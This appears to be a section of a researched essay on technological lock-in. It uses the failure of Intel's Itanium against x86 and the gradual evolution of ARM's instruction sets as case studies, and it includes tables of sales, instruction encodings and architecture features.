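Liebowitz and Margolis also argue in *Should Technology Choice Be a Concern of Antitrust Policy?* (1996) that better products replace established ones all the time. Their examples include compact discs, which replaced records, and VHS video recorders, which replaced Sony's Betamax. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The VHS machines RCA began selling in 1977 could record for four hours, against Betamax's two, and outsold it within months. This counts against the idea that an early lead decides which product wins. However, most buyers in 1977 were presumably getting their first recorder, so they had nothing to switch from.

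Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for groups that would stick with an inferior product over time, and found none. They concluded that the danger existed mainly in the minds of theorists. The result suggests that people are better at coordinating than Arthur's model allows. It is weak evidence about switching costs, because nobody in the laboratory had spent twenty years building on the inferior product.

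### Telling harmful lock-in from good sense

The 101 users in the earlier example would each gain 20 a year if everyone moved. If moving costs each of them the equivalent of 30 a year, they are right to stay, even though they would all agree that the rival is better. If it costs 5, lock-in is harmful, since each user misses out on 15 a year only because nobody will go first.

Liebowitz and Margolis use a similar test. An old choice can persist without doing any harm, like the side on which someone parts their hair. It can also turn out worse than an alternative that nobody could have judged properly at the time, which is unlucky but was not a mistake. They count lock-in as a failure only if people knew of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not take it. Several kinds of evidence would help to show which case applies:

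| Evidence | Suggests a sensible refusal | Suggests harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | The gain is smaller than the cost of moving | The gain is clearly larger than the cost of moving |
| Choices of newcomers with nothing to convert | Many choose the old design even when they don't need compatibility | They choose the new design unless they need compatibility |
| Answers to "would you move if everyone else did?" | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
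| Places where someone organised a joint move | People regret it | People are better off and stay |

One weakness of the test is that Liebowitz and Margolis count the difficulty of organising a joint move as a cost of switching. Almost any design that lasts will then look efficient, because its survival can always be attributed to that cost. The distinction still helps predict what would bring about a change. Cheaper porting can persuade people who had good reason not to switch, but people in a harmful lock-in mainly need a way to move together.

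### Converters and gradual moves

A converter lets people who adopt a new design keep using what others made for the old one. Binary translation, which converts machine code from one instruction set to another, does this for software. If a converter preserves a share c of the old network's value, the first person to move loses only (1 − c)bn. In the example, where bn is 100 and the rival is better by 20, nobody moves if a free converter preserves 70% of the value, but if it preserves 85%, each person gains by moving even if nobody else does.

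Designers can also build compatibility in from the start. The United States first adopted a colour television standard whose broadcasts could not be seen on existing black-and-white sets. After a brief trial, the regulator replaced it with one that worked on both kinds of set. Sometimes people keep both products. Early DVD players could not record, but many households kept a video recorder as well, so the DVD could succeed on its other merits.

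A gradual move splits up the cost, which changes the calculation. Suppose three of the haulage company's ten programs account for 70% of the savings and 30% of the cost. Moving those three would cost $60,000 and save $28,000 a year, so the move would pay for itself in just over two years. The other seven would cost $140,000 to move and save only $12,000 a year, so the company will probably leave them on the old servers, perhaps for as long as it needs them.

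When a whole market moves gradually, newcomers adopt the new design while established users keep the old one. Nobody pays to convert, but the two groups lose compatibility with each other. Farrell and Klemperer note that early movers bear most of this loss, so a worthwhile change may never start. The change can also happen too fast, because people who leave the old design ignore the harm to those who stay.

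A converter that runs old programs well on new machines can help those machines sell. But it also leaves developers little reason to write for the new design, since programs written for the old one reach users of both. The old interface can therefore stay in use for longer.

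## Why did Itanium fail to replace x86?

The first Itanium chips contained circuits for running x86 programs, but few customers moved. Markoff and Lohr (2002), in the New York Times report *Intel's Huge Bet Turns Iffy*, put the cost of bringing the first chip to market at an estimated $5 billion and considered only IBM's System/360 a bigger computing project. It is doubtful that Itanium was ever better than x86 for most programs, so its failure may not show, as people who argue from lock-in claim, that customers would not leave x86 even for a better design.

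### The bet on compilers

A program lists its instructions in order, but a fast processor can start several in each clock cycle, the tick that paces its circuits, if none needs another's result. To add two numbers held in memory, it has to load the first, load the second, add them and store the sum. The two loads can start together, but the addition has to wait for both, and the store for the addition.

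Most fast processors are superscalar, which means their circuits work out, as the program runs, which instructions can execute at the same time. Smotherman's *Understanding EPIC Architectures and Implementations* divides this work into three jobs: finding independent instructions, assigning each one to a circuit that can carry it out, and deciding when it starts. The first job grows quickly because the hardware has to compare every instruction with every other. Four instructions make 6 pairs, and eight make 28. Many superscalar processors also execute instructions out of order, so when one instruction has to wait for data, later ones that don't need its result go ahead.

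In the 1980s, two small firms, Cydrome and Multiflow, sold machines that left all three jobs to the compiler, a style called VLIW, for "very long instruction word". The compiler wrote a complete timetable, with a place for every circuit in every cycle. Smotherman's timetable for the addition above, on a machine with four circuits, has 16 places, 12 of them empty. Each timetable also fits only one model. A cheaper machine with a single loading circuit could not follow it, so every new model could require customers to recompile their programs.

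Itanium's designers wanted simple hardware without this drawback. Their compiler would mark which instructions were independent, but the chip would still assign them to circuits and decide when they started. They called the approach EPIC, for "explicitly parallel instruction computing". In *EPIC*, Schlansker and Rau (2000) trace it to two beliefs they held when they began the research at Hewlett-Packard (HP) in 1989. They believed that a highly parallel processor would fit on a single chip by about 1998, and that superscalar processors would become so complex that their clock speeds would suffer and progress would level off. They conceded that supporters of superscalar designs still disputed the second belief in 2000. If it was right, x86 would run into a limit that Itanium could avoid.

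### Inside an Itanium program

An Itanium processor reads its instructions in bundles of 128 bits:

| Part of the bundle | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 5 bits | Gives the types of the three instructions and marks where a group of independent instructions ends |
| First instruction | 41 bits | One command |
| Second instruction | 41 bits | One command |
| Third instruction | 41 bits | One command |

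A group of independent instructions can span several bundles. A chip that starts three instructions per cycle and a later one that starts six can therefore run the same program, with the later chip starting more of each group at once.

Itanium's instructions were long because it had 128 general registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on. Most rivals had 32. Identifying one of 128 registers takes 7 bits, so an addition, which involves three registers, used 21 of its 41 bits to identify them. Counting the template, each instruction took nearly 43 bits, which made programs at least a third larger than on a typical rival with 32-bit instructions. The template also restricted the compiler because it had only 5 bits, and Smotherman calculates that covering every mix of instruction types and group endings would take 11. Many mixes were therefore unavailable, and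 compilers sometimes had to fill a place with an instruction that did nothing.

Marking independent instructions helps only if a program has enough of them, and the designers expected two features to create more. The first is predication. Suppose the online shop charges 5 for delivery on orders up to 50 and nothing on larger ones. An ordinary compiler produces a branch, which compares the total with 50 and jumps to one of two pieces of code. The processor guesses which way the branch will go and starts work early, but discards that work if the guess is wrong. In *Motivations and Design Approach for the IA-64 64-Bit Instruction Set Architecture*, the talk in which Intel and HP unveiled the design, Crawford and Huck (1997) said that wrong guesses could reduce the performance of processors of the time by 20 to 30%.

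On Itanium, the comparison sets two one-bit flags, or predicates, one true if the total is above 50 and the other true if it is not. The compiler attaches the first flag to "charge 0" and the second to "charge 5", and removes the jump. The processor can start both instructions at once, but only the one whose flag is true takes effect. Huck, HP's speaker, compared this to a bank teller who fills in both a deposit slip and a withdrawal slip as the customer walks in. He cited a University of Illinois simulation in which predication removed over half of all branches and over 40% of the wrong guesses. Predication always wastes some work, though, and Huck warned that compilers could overuse it.

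The other feature is the speculative load. Fetching a number from memory is slow, so the compiler should start the load early, ideally before the branch that decides whether the program needs the number. But an early load may use an invalid address and crash a program that would never have reached the load in its original place. Itanium's speculative load records the error without stopping the program. A separate check, left in the load's original place, reports the error only if the program gets that far. A similar pair of instructions lets the compiler move a load ahead of a store that might change the same number. If the store does change it, the processor loads the number again.

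Crawford, Intel's speaker, applied the two features together to a few lines from a program that places eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The longest path through the code fell from 13 cycles to 7, and only one of three branches remained. He estimated that processors guess wrong on 30 to 40% of such branches and that each wrong guess lost ten cycles or more, so removing two branches could save roughly as much time again. But he counted every load as taking exactly two cycles.

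### When the data arrives late

In practice, nobody compiling a program can know how long each load from memory will take. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small memories close to the computing circuits. A load is quick if the data is in a cache, and can take many times longer if it isn't. That depends on what the program, and any others sharing the machine, did just before.

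Suppose the shop's program looks up the prices of two items, A and B, then does five steps of work on each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that two processors can run the program, and each starts one instruction per cycle. A price in the cache is ready two cycles after its load starts, and a price further away takes ten. The compiler puts the two loads first, then the work on A, then the work on B. One processor must follow this order, while the other can reorder the instructions.

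| Which price is late | Fixed order | Reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 cycles | 12 cycles |
| Only A | 20 cycles | 15 cycles |
| Only B | 16 cycles | 16 cycles |
| Both | 20 cycles | 20 cycles |

When only A is late, its price arrives in time for cycle 11. The fixed schedule waits until then, although B's price has been available since cycle 4. The reordering processor finishes the work on B during the wait. A better compiler can't fix this by putting B first, because the program would then stall whenever B was late. The right order differs from one run to the next, but the compiler has to choose a single order for every run.

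If one load in ten is late, this tiny program takes only about 3.5% longer on average with the fixed order. The slowdown is greater when the work on B also includes slow loads, because a reordering processor can start them while it waits for A.

Schlansker and Rau knew about this problem. They listed load times among the things a compiler cannot know for certain, along with which way branches will go and whether two instructions use the same memory location. They proposed letting the compiler "play the odds" by planning for the likely case. The processor might stall in other cases, but they expected those to be infrequent.

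Relying on the compiler was reasonable for scientific calculations, which often step through memory in a regular pattern. It was riskier for databases and most office software, and the test results fit this. In May 2002, Intel estimated that the second chip, Itanium 2, would score 1,350 on a standard test of numerical work, and expected this to lead the industry. OSNews, a technology news site, agreed that its numerical performance was the best available, but called its performance on other work average to good. The chip's generous hardware for numerical work also contributed to this difference.

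Good compilers also helped Itanium's competitors, because much of what a compiler could do for Itanium it could also do for a processor that reordered instructions. Smotherman reports that HP's PA-8000, an earlier processor of this kind with an ordinary instruction set, ran one set of tests 38% faster and another 53% faster when engineers compiled them specifically for it instead of for its predecessor.

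### Twelve years to the first chip

Cydrome and Multiflow both closed after a few years, and HP hired their leading designers, including Rau. In 1993 an HP team simulated an EPIC processor and a conventional one, and the EPIC design was more than twice as fast. HP had also concluded that a company its size could no longer afford to develop processors alone, and at the end of the year it approached Intel.

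Intel needed a 64-bit design. A 32-bit processor can give separate addresses to 2³² bytes of memory, about 4 gigabytes, and large databases were going to need more. Intel had been planning a 64-bit version of x86 but found it difficult, and cancelled the plan after seeing HP's work. The two companies announced their alliance in June 1994 and aimed to deliver a chip in 1998. (Markoff and Lohr give late 1997 as the original date.)

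Intel and HP promised in 1997 that Itanium chips would run existing x86 programs. Analysts expected Itanium to take over large servers first, then small ones, and eventually PCs. Intel was more cautious in public, saying x86 would stay for the foreseeable future. Gwennap (1997), writing in the trade journal Microprocessor Report, expected the new approach to give the first Itanium chip an advantage over its "old-fashioned competitors" in 1999.

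By then the project was in trouble. About 500 people worked on the first chip, many of them recent graduates, and Intel later admitted that the team was too inexperienced. When the team first laid out the circuits in mid-1996, the chip was far too large, the worst overrun that Crawford, its chief architect, had ever seen. The team shrank several parts, including the cache and the circuits for running x86 programs, and had to wait for a newer manufacturing process. HP started its own team on a second chip in 1996, partly to have more control.

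Intel launched Itanium on 29 May 2001, and the first systems reached customers in June. It was slower than Intel's 32-bit Pentium chips, and even more so when running programs written for those chips. Itanium 2, the chip from HP's team, followed in July 2002 and was about twice as fast. In 2003 AMD began selling Opteron, the first x86-64 processor, and Intel adopted the same 64-bit instructions for its Xeon server chips the following year.

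Dell and IBM gave up Itanium servers in 2005. Intel kept making the chips, mostly for HP, but the last generation, released in 2017, was mostly a slightly faster version of the one before. Intel shipped the last Itanium chips in July 2021, and the Linux developers removed support for Itanium in November 2023.

### Forecasts and sales

The industry expected large Itanium sales. Klein's *Itanium (IA-64), an Obituary* reports that the market-research firm IDC predicted in 1997 that sales would reach $38 billion in 2001. Network Computing reported that IDC later forecast $28 billion for 2004.

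| Forecast made | For the year | Forecast | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2001 | $38 billion | $13.7 million in the third quarter |
| 2000 | 2004 | $28 billion | $1.4 to 1.5 billion |
| About 2005 | 2009 | $6.6 billion | HP, with nearly all the market, was selling $3.5 billion a year by the end of 2009 |

The 2001 figure, from NT Compatible's *itanium sales off to a slow start*, is for the first full quarter of sales, when fewer than 500 servers were sold. Computable's *verkoop itanium servers ver beneden peil* (2005) reports sales of 18,730 servers in 2003 and 33,623 in 2004, for $1.5 billion in all, about 95% below the forecast. IDC's own total for 2004 was $1.4 billion. Sales were growing quickly, but from almost nothing. In 2007 manufacturers sold about 55,000 Itanium servers and 8.4 million x86 servers.

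In January 2004, Intel's head of server chips still believed that Itanium would one day outsell Xeon, but IDC was cutting its Itanium forecast for 2007 because of competition from 64-bit x86 chips (The Register, 2004). EE Journal (2011) described the newest Itanium, with 3.1 billion transistors, as a brilliant piece of engineering that hardly anybody was buying.

Itanium did better against the processors in other large servers. In mid-2008 it took 26% of the revenue in a market it shared with IBM's Power and Sun's SPARC. Much of this came from customers of companies that had decided to retire their older designs. HP gave up PA-RISC for Itanium, Compaq gave up Alpha, and Silicon Graphics gave up MIPS. IBM and Sun kept developing their own processors, and most of their customers stayed. Itanium seems to have spread mainly where the old design was being withdrawn, and few customers with a free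 choice seem to have preferred it.

Intel could not withdraw x86 in the same way, because AMD also had the right to make x86 chips. Intel and HP owned the rights to Itanium, so a successful move would also have left AMD without the right to make the chips that replaced x86.

### Four explanations

Many accounts blame poor compatibility. Tom's Hardware's *Former Intel CPU engineer details how internal x86-64 efforts were suppressed* (2024) attributes Itanium's poor reception to its poor performance on existing x86 programs. A business that had bought its programs as machine code would have paid for a new server only to run them more slowly.

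Legacy lock-in mattered less to customers who wrote their own software, but some of them, including Google, also refused Itanium. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said in 2002 that low power consumption mattered most in its data centres. Itanium 2 gave off 130 watts of heat, which recompiling the software would not have changed, and Markoff and Lohr wrote that the chip was not even a contender there.

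Supercomputers are a better test of why Itanium failed, because their users often have the source code and their calculations suit a compiler's fixed schedule. Itanium did best there, as we would expect if poor compatibility and unpredictable loads were its main problems. In November 2004, 84 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used it. By June 2012 only one did, as buyers had moved to clusters of x86-64 machines. These buyers had been able to switch to Itanium and then away from it, so the difficulty of converting programs can't explain why they left.

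A second explanation is that compilers never became good enough. Intel had already met this problem with its i860 processor of 1989, which could start two instructions at once, one integer and one floating-point, if a bit in the program marked them as a pair. Compilers mostly failed to use this feature, so the chip ran far below its potential and sold poorly. Itanium had a more flexible way of marking instructions that could run together, but it too depended on compilers that nobody had written yet.

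Bob Colwell, chief architect of Intel's Pentium Pro, considered Itanium a hopelessly complicated combination of untried changes, according to a review of his book *The Pentium Chronicles*. Gordon Bell, a veteran computer designer then at Microsoft, made the same criticism to Markoff and Lohr in 2002. Their criticism went beyond the compiler, since predication, speculative loads, the new bundles and the x86 circuits all had to work in the same first product.

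The delay did at least as much damage. Crawford estimated that processors were doubling in speed every 18 months. At that rate, competing chips became four times as fast between Itanium's target date of 1998 and its launch in 2001. A design twice as fast as its rivals in 1998 would have been half as fast as rival chips in 2001. The actual loss was smaller because the delay also let Itanium use a better manufacturing process, but it could easily have erased the advantage HP saw in its simulations.

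Customers had also learned to wait for the second Itanium chip, and companies were cutting spending on new computer projects in a weak economy. About eight months after the launch, OSNews reported that Dell had discontinued its Itanium workstation for lack of demand. Opteron, the first x86-64 chip, went on sale more than a year after that report, so competition from x86-64 did not cause the first Itanium to fail.

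Price is the remaining explanation. The initial $5 billion comes to about $27,000 for each of the 184,000 Itanium systems sold from 2001 through 2007, compared with about $600 if spread over the x86 servers sold in 2007 alone. Intel didn't set prices this way, but the comparison shows how hard it is to fund a separate line of processors from small sales. Makers of large servers also had to spend tens of millions of dollars designing supporting chips for Itanium.

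The causes also aggravated each other, so nobody can assign each a fixed share of the blame. The oversized first chip led to both the delay and the cuts to its x86 circuits, and small sales gave software companies little reason to produce Itanium versions of their programs. Still, the order of events helps in weighing the causes. The first chip was late and slow before customers had any 64-bit x86 alternative, and x86-64 arrived just as the second chip was fixing some of those problems.

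### What AMD did differently

AMD announced its 64-bit plans on 5 October 1999, the day after Intel revealed the name Itanium, and both companies offered 64-bit processors for servers in the same few years. AMD was the smaller and weaker company, and Markoff and Lohr noted its poorer reputation for manufacturing and business execution, so resources and reputation don't explain Itanium's failure.

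AMD kept the x86 instruction set and added 64-bit registers and addresses. According to AMD, this took only 2 to 3% more silicon. A customer could buy an Opteron server, run existing 32-bit programs at full speed, and move them to 64-bit versions one at a time, starting with the most valuable, or not at all. By 2009 most new servers had x86-64 processors, either AMD's or Intel's.

Intel might have been able to do the same. According to Tom's Hardware, Colwell recalled that the Pentium 4, which went on sale in 2000, contained a 64-bit version of x86. He said managers had it disabled to protect Itanium and threatened to fire him if he kept arguing for it. This is one engineer's memory after two decades, and some readers doubted that the disabled version matched AMD's. But Markoff and Lohr wrote in 2002 that Intel was secretly working on a 64-bit Pentium, called Yamhill, as a fallback. They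 predicted that companies would be reluctant to rewrite their software for Itanium if Yamhill offered an easier way to move to 64 bits.

Itanium against Opteron is the closest to a controlled comparison, but it does not isolate the effect of compatibility. Opteron was also cheaper, reordered instructions as it ran, and was fast even for buyers who never used its 64-bit mode. Other failed designs help to separate these factors.

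| Design | Ran x86 programs | Compiler marked parallel instructions | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i860 (1989) | No | Yes, in pairs | Well below its potential | Failed |
| Alpha (1992) | Only through conversion | No | Among the fastest of its time | Small market, then retired |
| Itanium 2 (2002) | Slowly | Yes | Excellent for numerical work, ordinary otherwise | Small market, then retired |
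| x86-64 (2003) | At full speed | No | Good | Replaced 32-bit x86 |

Of these, Alpha, from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), is the most useful for the lock-in argument because it failed to displace x86 even without Itanium's technical problems. It was a clean 64-bit design that didn't need unusual compilers, it came to market nine years before Itanium, and it was among the fastest processors available for much of the 1990s. It also ran a version of Windows, but it made little headway against x86 because most Windows programs existed only as x86 machine code and x86 computers were much cheaper. DEC's own business was also in decline. Compaq bought the company in 1998 and decided in 2001 to replace Alpha with Itanium.

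### How much of this was lock-in?

Most buyers had nothing to gain by switching to the first Itanium. They would have been right to refuse it even if someone had converted all their software for free, so its failure is not evidence of lock-in.

Itanium 2's failure is harder to explain. It offered real gains in numerical work, and anyone whose programs needed more than 4 gigabytes of memory had a reason to leave 32-bit x86. For a company with many x86 programs, the cost of converting them probably outweighed the benefit. Then AMD removed the main reason to leave by adding 64-bit addresses to x86. From 2003, Itanium had to be better than an x86 that kept improving and had far larger sales to pay for the improvements. The prediction that the performance of superscalar processors would level off came true too late to help Itanium, if at all.

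Lock-in therefore probably raised the standard that Itanium had to meet, but Itanium would have struggled to meet a much lower one. Its failure is weak evidence that a clearly better design cannot replace an old one, because Itanium was not clearly better than x86. This also weakens the argument that if Intel and HP could not replace x86, an AI could not replace its own foundations. Alpha supports that argument better, though its price and DEC's decline make it an imperfect example too.

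The customers who adopted Itanium are the best evidence of lock-in in its history. HP had moved its largest business systems to Itanium and could not easily move them again. In 2008 it agreed to pay Intel about $440 million to keep producing and improving the chips through 2014, and in 2010 it agreed to pay another $250 million to extend this to 2017. HP also moved OpenVMS, an operating system created by DEC, from Alpha to Itanium. OpenVMS now runs on x86-64 as well, but its current owner plans to support the Itanium version until the end of 2035.

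## Why has ARM lasted since 1985, and how much of it is still the same?

ARM also began as an attempt to improve on the processors then on sale, but with far less money behind it than Itanium. Acorn, the British company that designed it, was best known for the BBC Micro, a home computer from 1981 that used the 8-bit 6502 processor. The IBM PC came out the same year, and Acorn wanted to compete with it by building a business machine with ten times the BBC Micro's performance at the same price. Its engineers tried the 16-bit processors on the market and found them expensive and only slightly faster than what they already had. The new 32-bit processors cost even more.

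Reports from the University of California, Berkeley, indicated that a chip with a small set of simple instructions could run faster than more complicated ones, an approach called RISC, for "reduced instruction set computer". Two of Acorn's engineers, Sophie Wilson and Steve Furber, then visited the small company developing the 6502 and saw high-school students laying out chips on Apple II computers, which made the job look manageable. Wilson designed an instruction set and tested it with a simulator written in BASIC on a BBC Micro. The project officially started in October 1983, and the first chips worked when they arrived about 18 months later, on 26 April 1985, whereas Intel and HP took seven years to get from their alliance to the first Itanium.

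The second version, ARM2, had about 30,000 transistors, less than half as many as Motorola's older 68000. On one common benchmark it was still about seven times as fast as a typical 68000 computer such as the Amiga. Its low transistor count also kept power consumption low, which mattered little in a desktop computer but became very important later. Acorn put the chip in its Archimedes computer in 1987, but PCs already had far more programs, and the Archimedes never came close to displacing them.

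### Many makers and no old programs

In 1990 Acorn moved the design team into a separate company, now called Arm, which worked closely with Apple. Arm sold designs to chipmakers for an upfront fee and a royalty on each chip, and did not make chips itself. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) points out that this lets Arm's customers compete with one another while relying on the same instruction set. Many of them buy finished processor designs. Others, such as Qualcomm, also have an architecture licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*, this licence allows them to develop and sell their own processors compatible with ARM's instruction set.

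Because ARM was licensed to other companies, its survival never depended on one manufacturer, whereas Itanium's came to depend on HP's willingness to pay Intel. DEC took a licence and built StrongARM, which ran at 233 MHz on one watt. Itanium 2, a much faster chip from a few years later, gave off 130 watts. Intel acquired StrongARM in a lawsuit settlement, developed a successor and later sold it to Marvell, another chip company. DEC no longer exists and Intel left that business, but neither event did ARM much harm.

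Mobile phones ran on batteries, so phone makers needed processors that used little power. They also had no old programs to protect, because they supplied the software with the phone and nobody expected it to run programs bought for a PC. In the terms used earlier for network effects, x86 had a large bn on the desktop but almost none in phones, television boxes, disk drives and other embedded devices (products with a computer built in). By 2005, about 98% of the mobile phones sold had at least one ARM processor. When smartphones created a large market for phone apps a few years later, developers wrote them for ARM because phones already used it.

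For its first twenty years, ARM grew in markets where x86 had no software advantage, so it did not have to overcome lock-in. It then gained a software advantage of its own.

### The register that held two things

The 1985 design included a clever economy that Arm later had to undo. Every processor keeps track of its place in a program with a program counter, which holds the address of an instruction in memory. It also keeps status flags, single bits that record facts such as whether the last comparison came out equal. Wilson's design packed both into one 32-bit register:

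| Position | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Bits 31 to 26 | 6 bits | Status flags |
| Bits 25 to 2 | 24 bits | Program counter, without its last two bits |
| Bits 1 and 0 | 2 bits | The processor's mode, such as "running an ordinary program" |

Each instruction took up 4 bytes and started at a multiple of 4, so the last two bits of its address were always zero. The processor could use those two positions to store its mode instead.

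When a device such as a keyboard interrupts the processor, the processor has to save its place and its flags so that it can resume later. Keeping both in one register let it save them in one operation instead of two. But it also limited addresses to 26 bits, including the two zeros, which allows 2²⁶ bytes, or 64 megabytes. A standard BBC Micro had 32 kilobytes, so the limit must have seemed remote.

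The combined register lasted about seven years. The ARM6, released in early 1992, had full 32-bit addresses, which left no room for the flags, so the designers moved them to a separate register. This broke programs that relied on the old layout. For example, if a program put the hexadecimal value 40008000 into the combined register, an early ARM would continue at address 8000 with the "equal" flag on. A newer ARM treats the whole value as an address and jumps more than a gigabyte into memory, where there is probably nothing to run.

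Arm eased the change with a compatibility mode, in which the ARM6 used the old layout and ran old programs as long as they stayed within the first 64 megabytes of memory. Acorn used this mode in its 1994 Risc PC so that existing software would keep working. The next version of the instruction set made the mode optional, and the one after removed it. From then on, anyone with an early Archimedes program generally needed an updated version of it.

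Such a step would have taken a great deal of work on x86. Arm could take it because few people depended on the old layout, and most of them were Acorn's customers. Phone makers were writing new software anyway, and they wrote it for the new layout. By the ripple formula, the change would have required much more work ten years later, when billions of devices relied on the design.

### Thumb and the 64-bit design

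Arm's next big change added a second set of instructions, called Thumb, without affecting existing programs. Thumb was for devices with little memory, and most of its instructions are 16 bits long instead of 32. A shorter instruction has less room for details, so many Thumb instructions can use only eight of the registers, and some jobs take more instructions. A processor with Thumb can switch between the two sets while a program runs, so programmers could use Thumb for most of a program and the longer instructions where speed mattered.

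AArch64, the 64-bit design that Arm announced in October 2011, was a new instruction set. The online shop's delivery charge shows how little the machine code has in common:

| | Original 32-bit ARM | Thumb | AArch64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | 05 00 80 e2 | 05 30 | 00 14 00 11 |
| Return | 1e ff 2f e1 | 70 47 | c0 03 5f d6 |
| Total length | 8 bytes | 4 bytes | 8 bytes |

The first instruction in the first column, 05 00 80 e2, would have worked on the chip Acorn tested in April 1985, and it works on any ARM processor that still has the old mode. In 64-bit mode, the same four bytes are not a valid instruction, so the program stops with an error.

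The designers also dropped some of the features that had made ARM distinctive. In the original set, nearly every instruction began with a four-bit condition and took effect only if the condition was true, a simpler relative of Itanium's predication. (The "e" in e2 means "always".) If the shop charges for delivery only on orders up to 50, the two versions look like this:

| Step | Original 32-bit ARM | AArch64 |
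|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cmp r0, #50` | `cmp w0, #50` |
| 2 | `addle r0, r0, #5` | `add w1, w0, #5` |
| 3 | | `csel w0, w1, w0, le` |

Both begin by comparing the order with 50. The old version then adds 5 only if the order was "less or equal". The new version always calculates the higher total in a spare register, then selects one of the two totals. This takes an extra step here, but removing the condition freed four bits in each instruction. The designers used some of them to roughly double the number of registers an instruction can use, which takes one more bit for each register it mentions.

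As with the ARM6, a period of overlap made the change bearable. Most of the first 64-bit ARM chips had both a 32-bit and a 64-bit mode, and a 64-bit operating system could run 32-bit apps alongside 64-bit ones. Apple was first to sell such a chip in a consumer product, the iPhone 5S of 2013. Samsung's first 64-bit design went into the Galaxy Note 4 but ran only in 32-bit mode, so buyers could not use the new instruction set. This did them no harm, since they had paid for a faster phone and all their apps worked.

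The 32-bit mode then began to disappear. Apple stopped supporting 32-bit iPhone apps in 2017. The ninth version of the architecture, which Arm announced in 2021, requires the 64-bit mode and allows the 32-bit one only for applications, so an operating system for these chips has to be 64-bit. Some chips have no 32-bit mode.

Since 2011 Arm has added to AArch64 almost every year, most recently in October 2026. Some additions speed up the matrix arithmetic that neural networks need, and one converts numbers in the way the web language JavaScript requires. Another, pointer authentication, helps a program detect when an attacker has tampered with an address. Its basic instructions use codes that older chips treat as "do nothing", so a developer can ship the same program for old and new chips, and it runs without the protection on the old ones.

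### Persistence, or replacement in stages?

If what counts is whether old machine code still runs, ARM has not lasted since 1985. Arm has replaced it, and a chip that has only the 64-bit mode cannot run anything compiled for Acorn's first processor. Someone who cites ARM as a forty-year-old foundation that nobody could change has picked a poor example. The record is more mixed if we compare the designs feature by feature:

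| Feature | First ARM, 1985 | AArch64 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an instruction | 32 bits | 32 bits |
| Arithmetic on numbers in memory | Load them into registers first | Load them into registers first |
| General registers | 16 at a time, 32 bits each | 31, 64 bits each |
| Program counter | Shares a register with the flags | Programs cannot use it as an ordinary register |
| Conditions | On nearly every instruction | On a few |
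| Saving registers to memory | Many in one instruction | Two in one instruction |

The last row matters because the instruction for saving many registers was one of the design's most important features for speed. Acorn's engineers had added it to take advantage of the cheap memory chips of the time. The general RISC style is what survived. A defender of Hanson's view could call this style the architecture and everything else content. But MIPS, Alpha and several other designs had the same style and died out, so it can't explain why ARM in particular has lasted.

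The better explanation is that much around the instruction set stayed the same. Programmers kept the same source code and much the same compilers, and could produce a 64-bit version of a well-written program mostly by recompiling it. Chip companies kept their licences, engineers and supplier. For some years at each change, the same chip could also run both old and new programs, so people could buy a new chip without immediately giving up their old programs.

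This overlap also helps explain why phone makers did not leave Arm. In 2011 they faced a new instruction set whichever supplier they chose, and MIPS had offered 64-bit designs since the early 1990s. But only an ARM chip could run both AArch64 code and the existing 32-bit apps at full speed, with no extra effort from the user. Customers were tied to Arm as a supplier, so they followed it to the new instruction set, which made the old one easier to replace. AMD used the same advantage to extend x86.

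Even so, ten years passed between the announcement of AArch64 and the version that restricted the old mode to applications. Arm spent only a small part of that time designing the instructions, and most of it waiting for people to replace their phones and for developers to update their apps. Faster engineering at Arm would not have shortened that wait by much. Apple, which controls both its phones and its app store, finished the move in about four years.

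### Where ARM stands in 2026

Almost every smartphone in the world runs on ARM, according to the German investor report *Arm Holdings Quartalszahlen* (2026). In PCs its share is about 20% of shipments, a figure from Arm that appears in IT之家's *Arm 2027 财年第二财季营收 14.4 亿美元同比增长 27% 创 Q2 历史新高* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results. Servers have changed fastest. The same report gives ARM's share at the largest cloud companies as 15% in 2024 and more than half in 2025, and CNA's *Arm beats second-quarter revenue estimates on AI and data-center demand* (2026) adds that Arm expects over 60% by the end of 2026. In a letter to shareholders, Arm (2026) wrote that its first billion server-class cores took six years to ship and the next 500 million took nine months. (A core is one complete processor, and a server chip has many.)

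Arm has an interest in these numbers, and the server figures leave out the many businesses that run their own machines. Still, the pattern fits the lock-in argument quite well. ARM is strongest in phones, which started with no old programs, and weakest in PCs, whose owners often have Windows programs that exist only as x86 machine code. The big cloud companies are in between and have the source code for much of what they run. Low power consumption could explain part of the pattern, because it matters more in a phone or a large data centre than on a desk.

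Success has also strained the business model. In March 2026 Arm announced the first chip of its own, a data-centre processor called the AGI CPU, which competes with some licensees' products. Arm has also been in court with Qualcomm, one of its largest licensees. In October a jury found that Arm had breached Qualcomm's architecture licence and interfered in its dealings with Meta, but awarded only $2 in damages and rejected Qualcomm's other claims, Tom's Hardware reports. Companies that chose ARM because its owner did not compete with them now have a reason to look for an alternative.

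### RISC-V, the would-be successor

The main alternative is RISC-V, which also began at Berkeley, in 2010. It is an open instruction set that anyone may use without paying for a licence. Designers start with a small base and add the optional extensions they need.

RISC-V has more software than its age would suggest. The 98% of Debian packages that build for it include most of what an ordinary Linux server or desktop needs. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* partly credits earlier migrations, which led developers to prepare their packages for more than one instruction set. The work of supporting ARM has thus made it easier to leave ARM. But Debian has tens of thousands of packages, so the missing 2% amounts to hundreds, and other packages may depend on them.

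Estimates of how many chips use RISC-V are less reliable. *RISC-V迎來爆發期 全球市占突破25% 中國藉開源優勢加速「彎道超車」* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, puts RISC-V's share of the world chip market above 25% but does not explain what the figure counts. Even if the figure is right, most of these chips are probably small controllers inside other products, where RISC-V has traditionally been used. Arm's licensees reported more than 10 billion chips in a single quarter of 2026.

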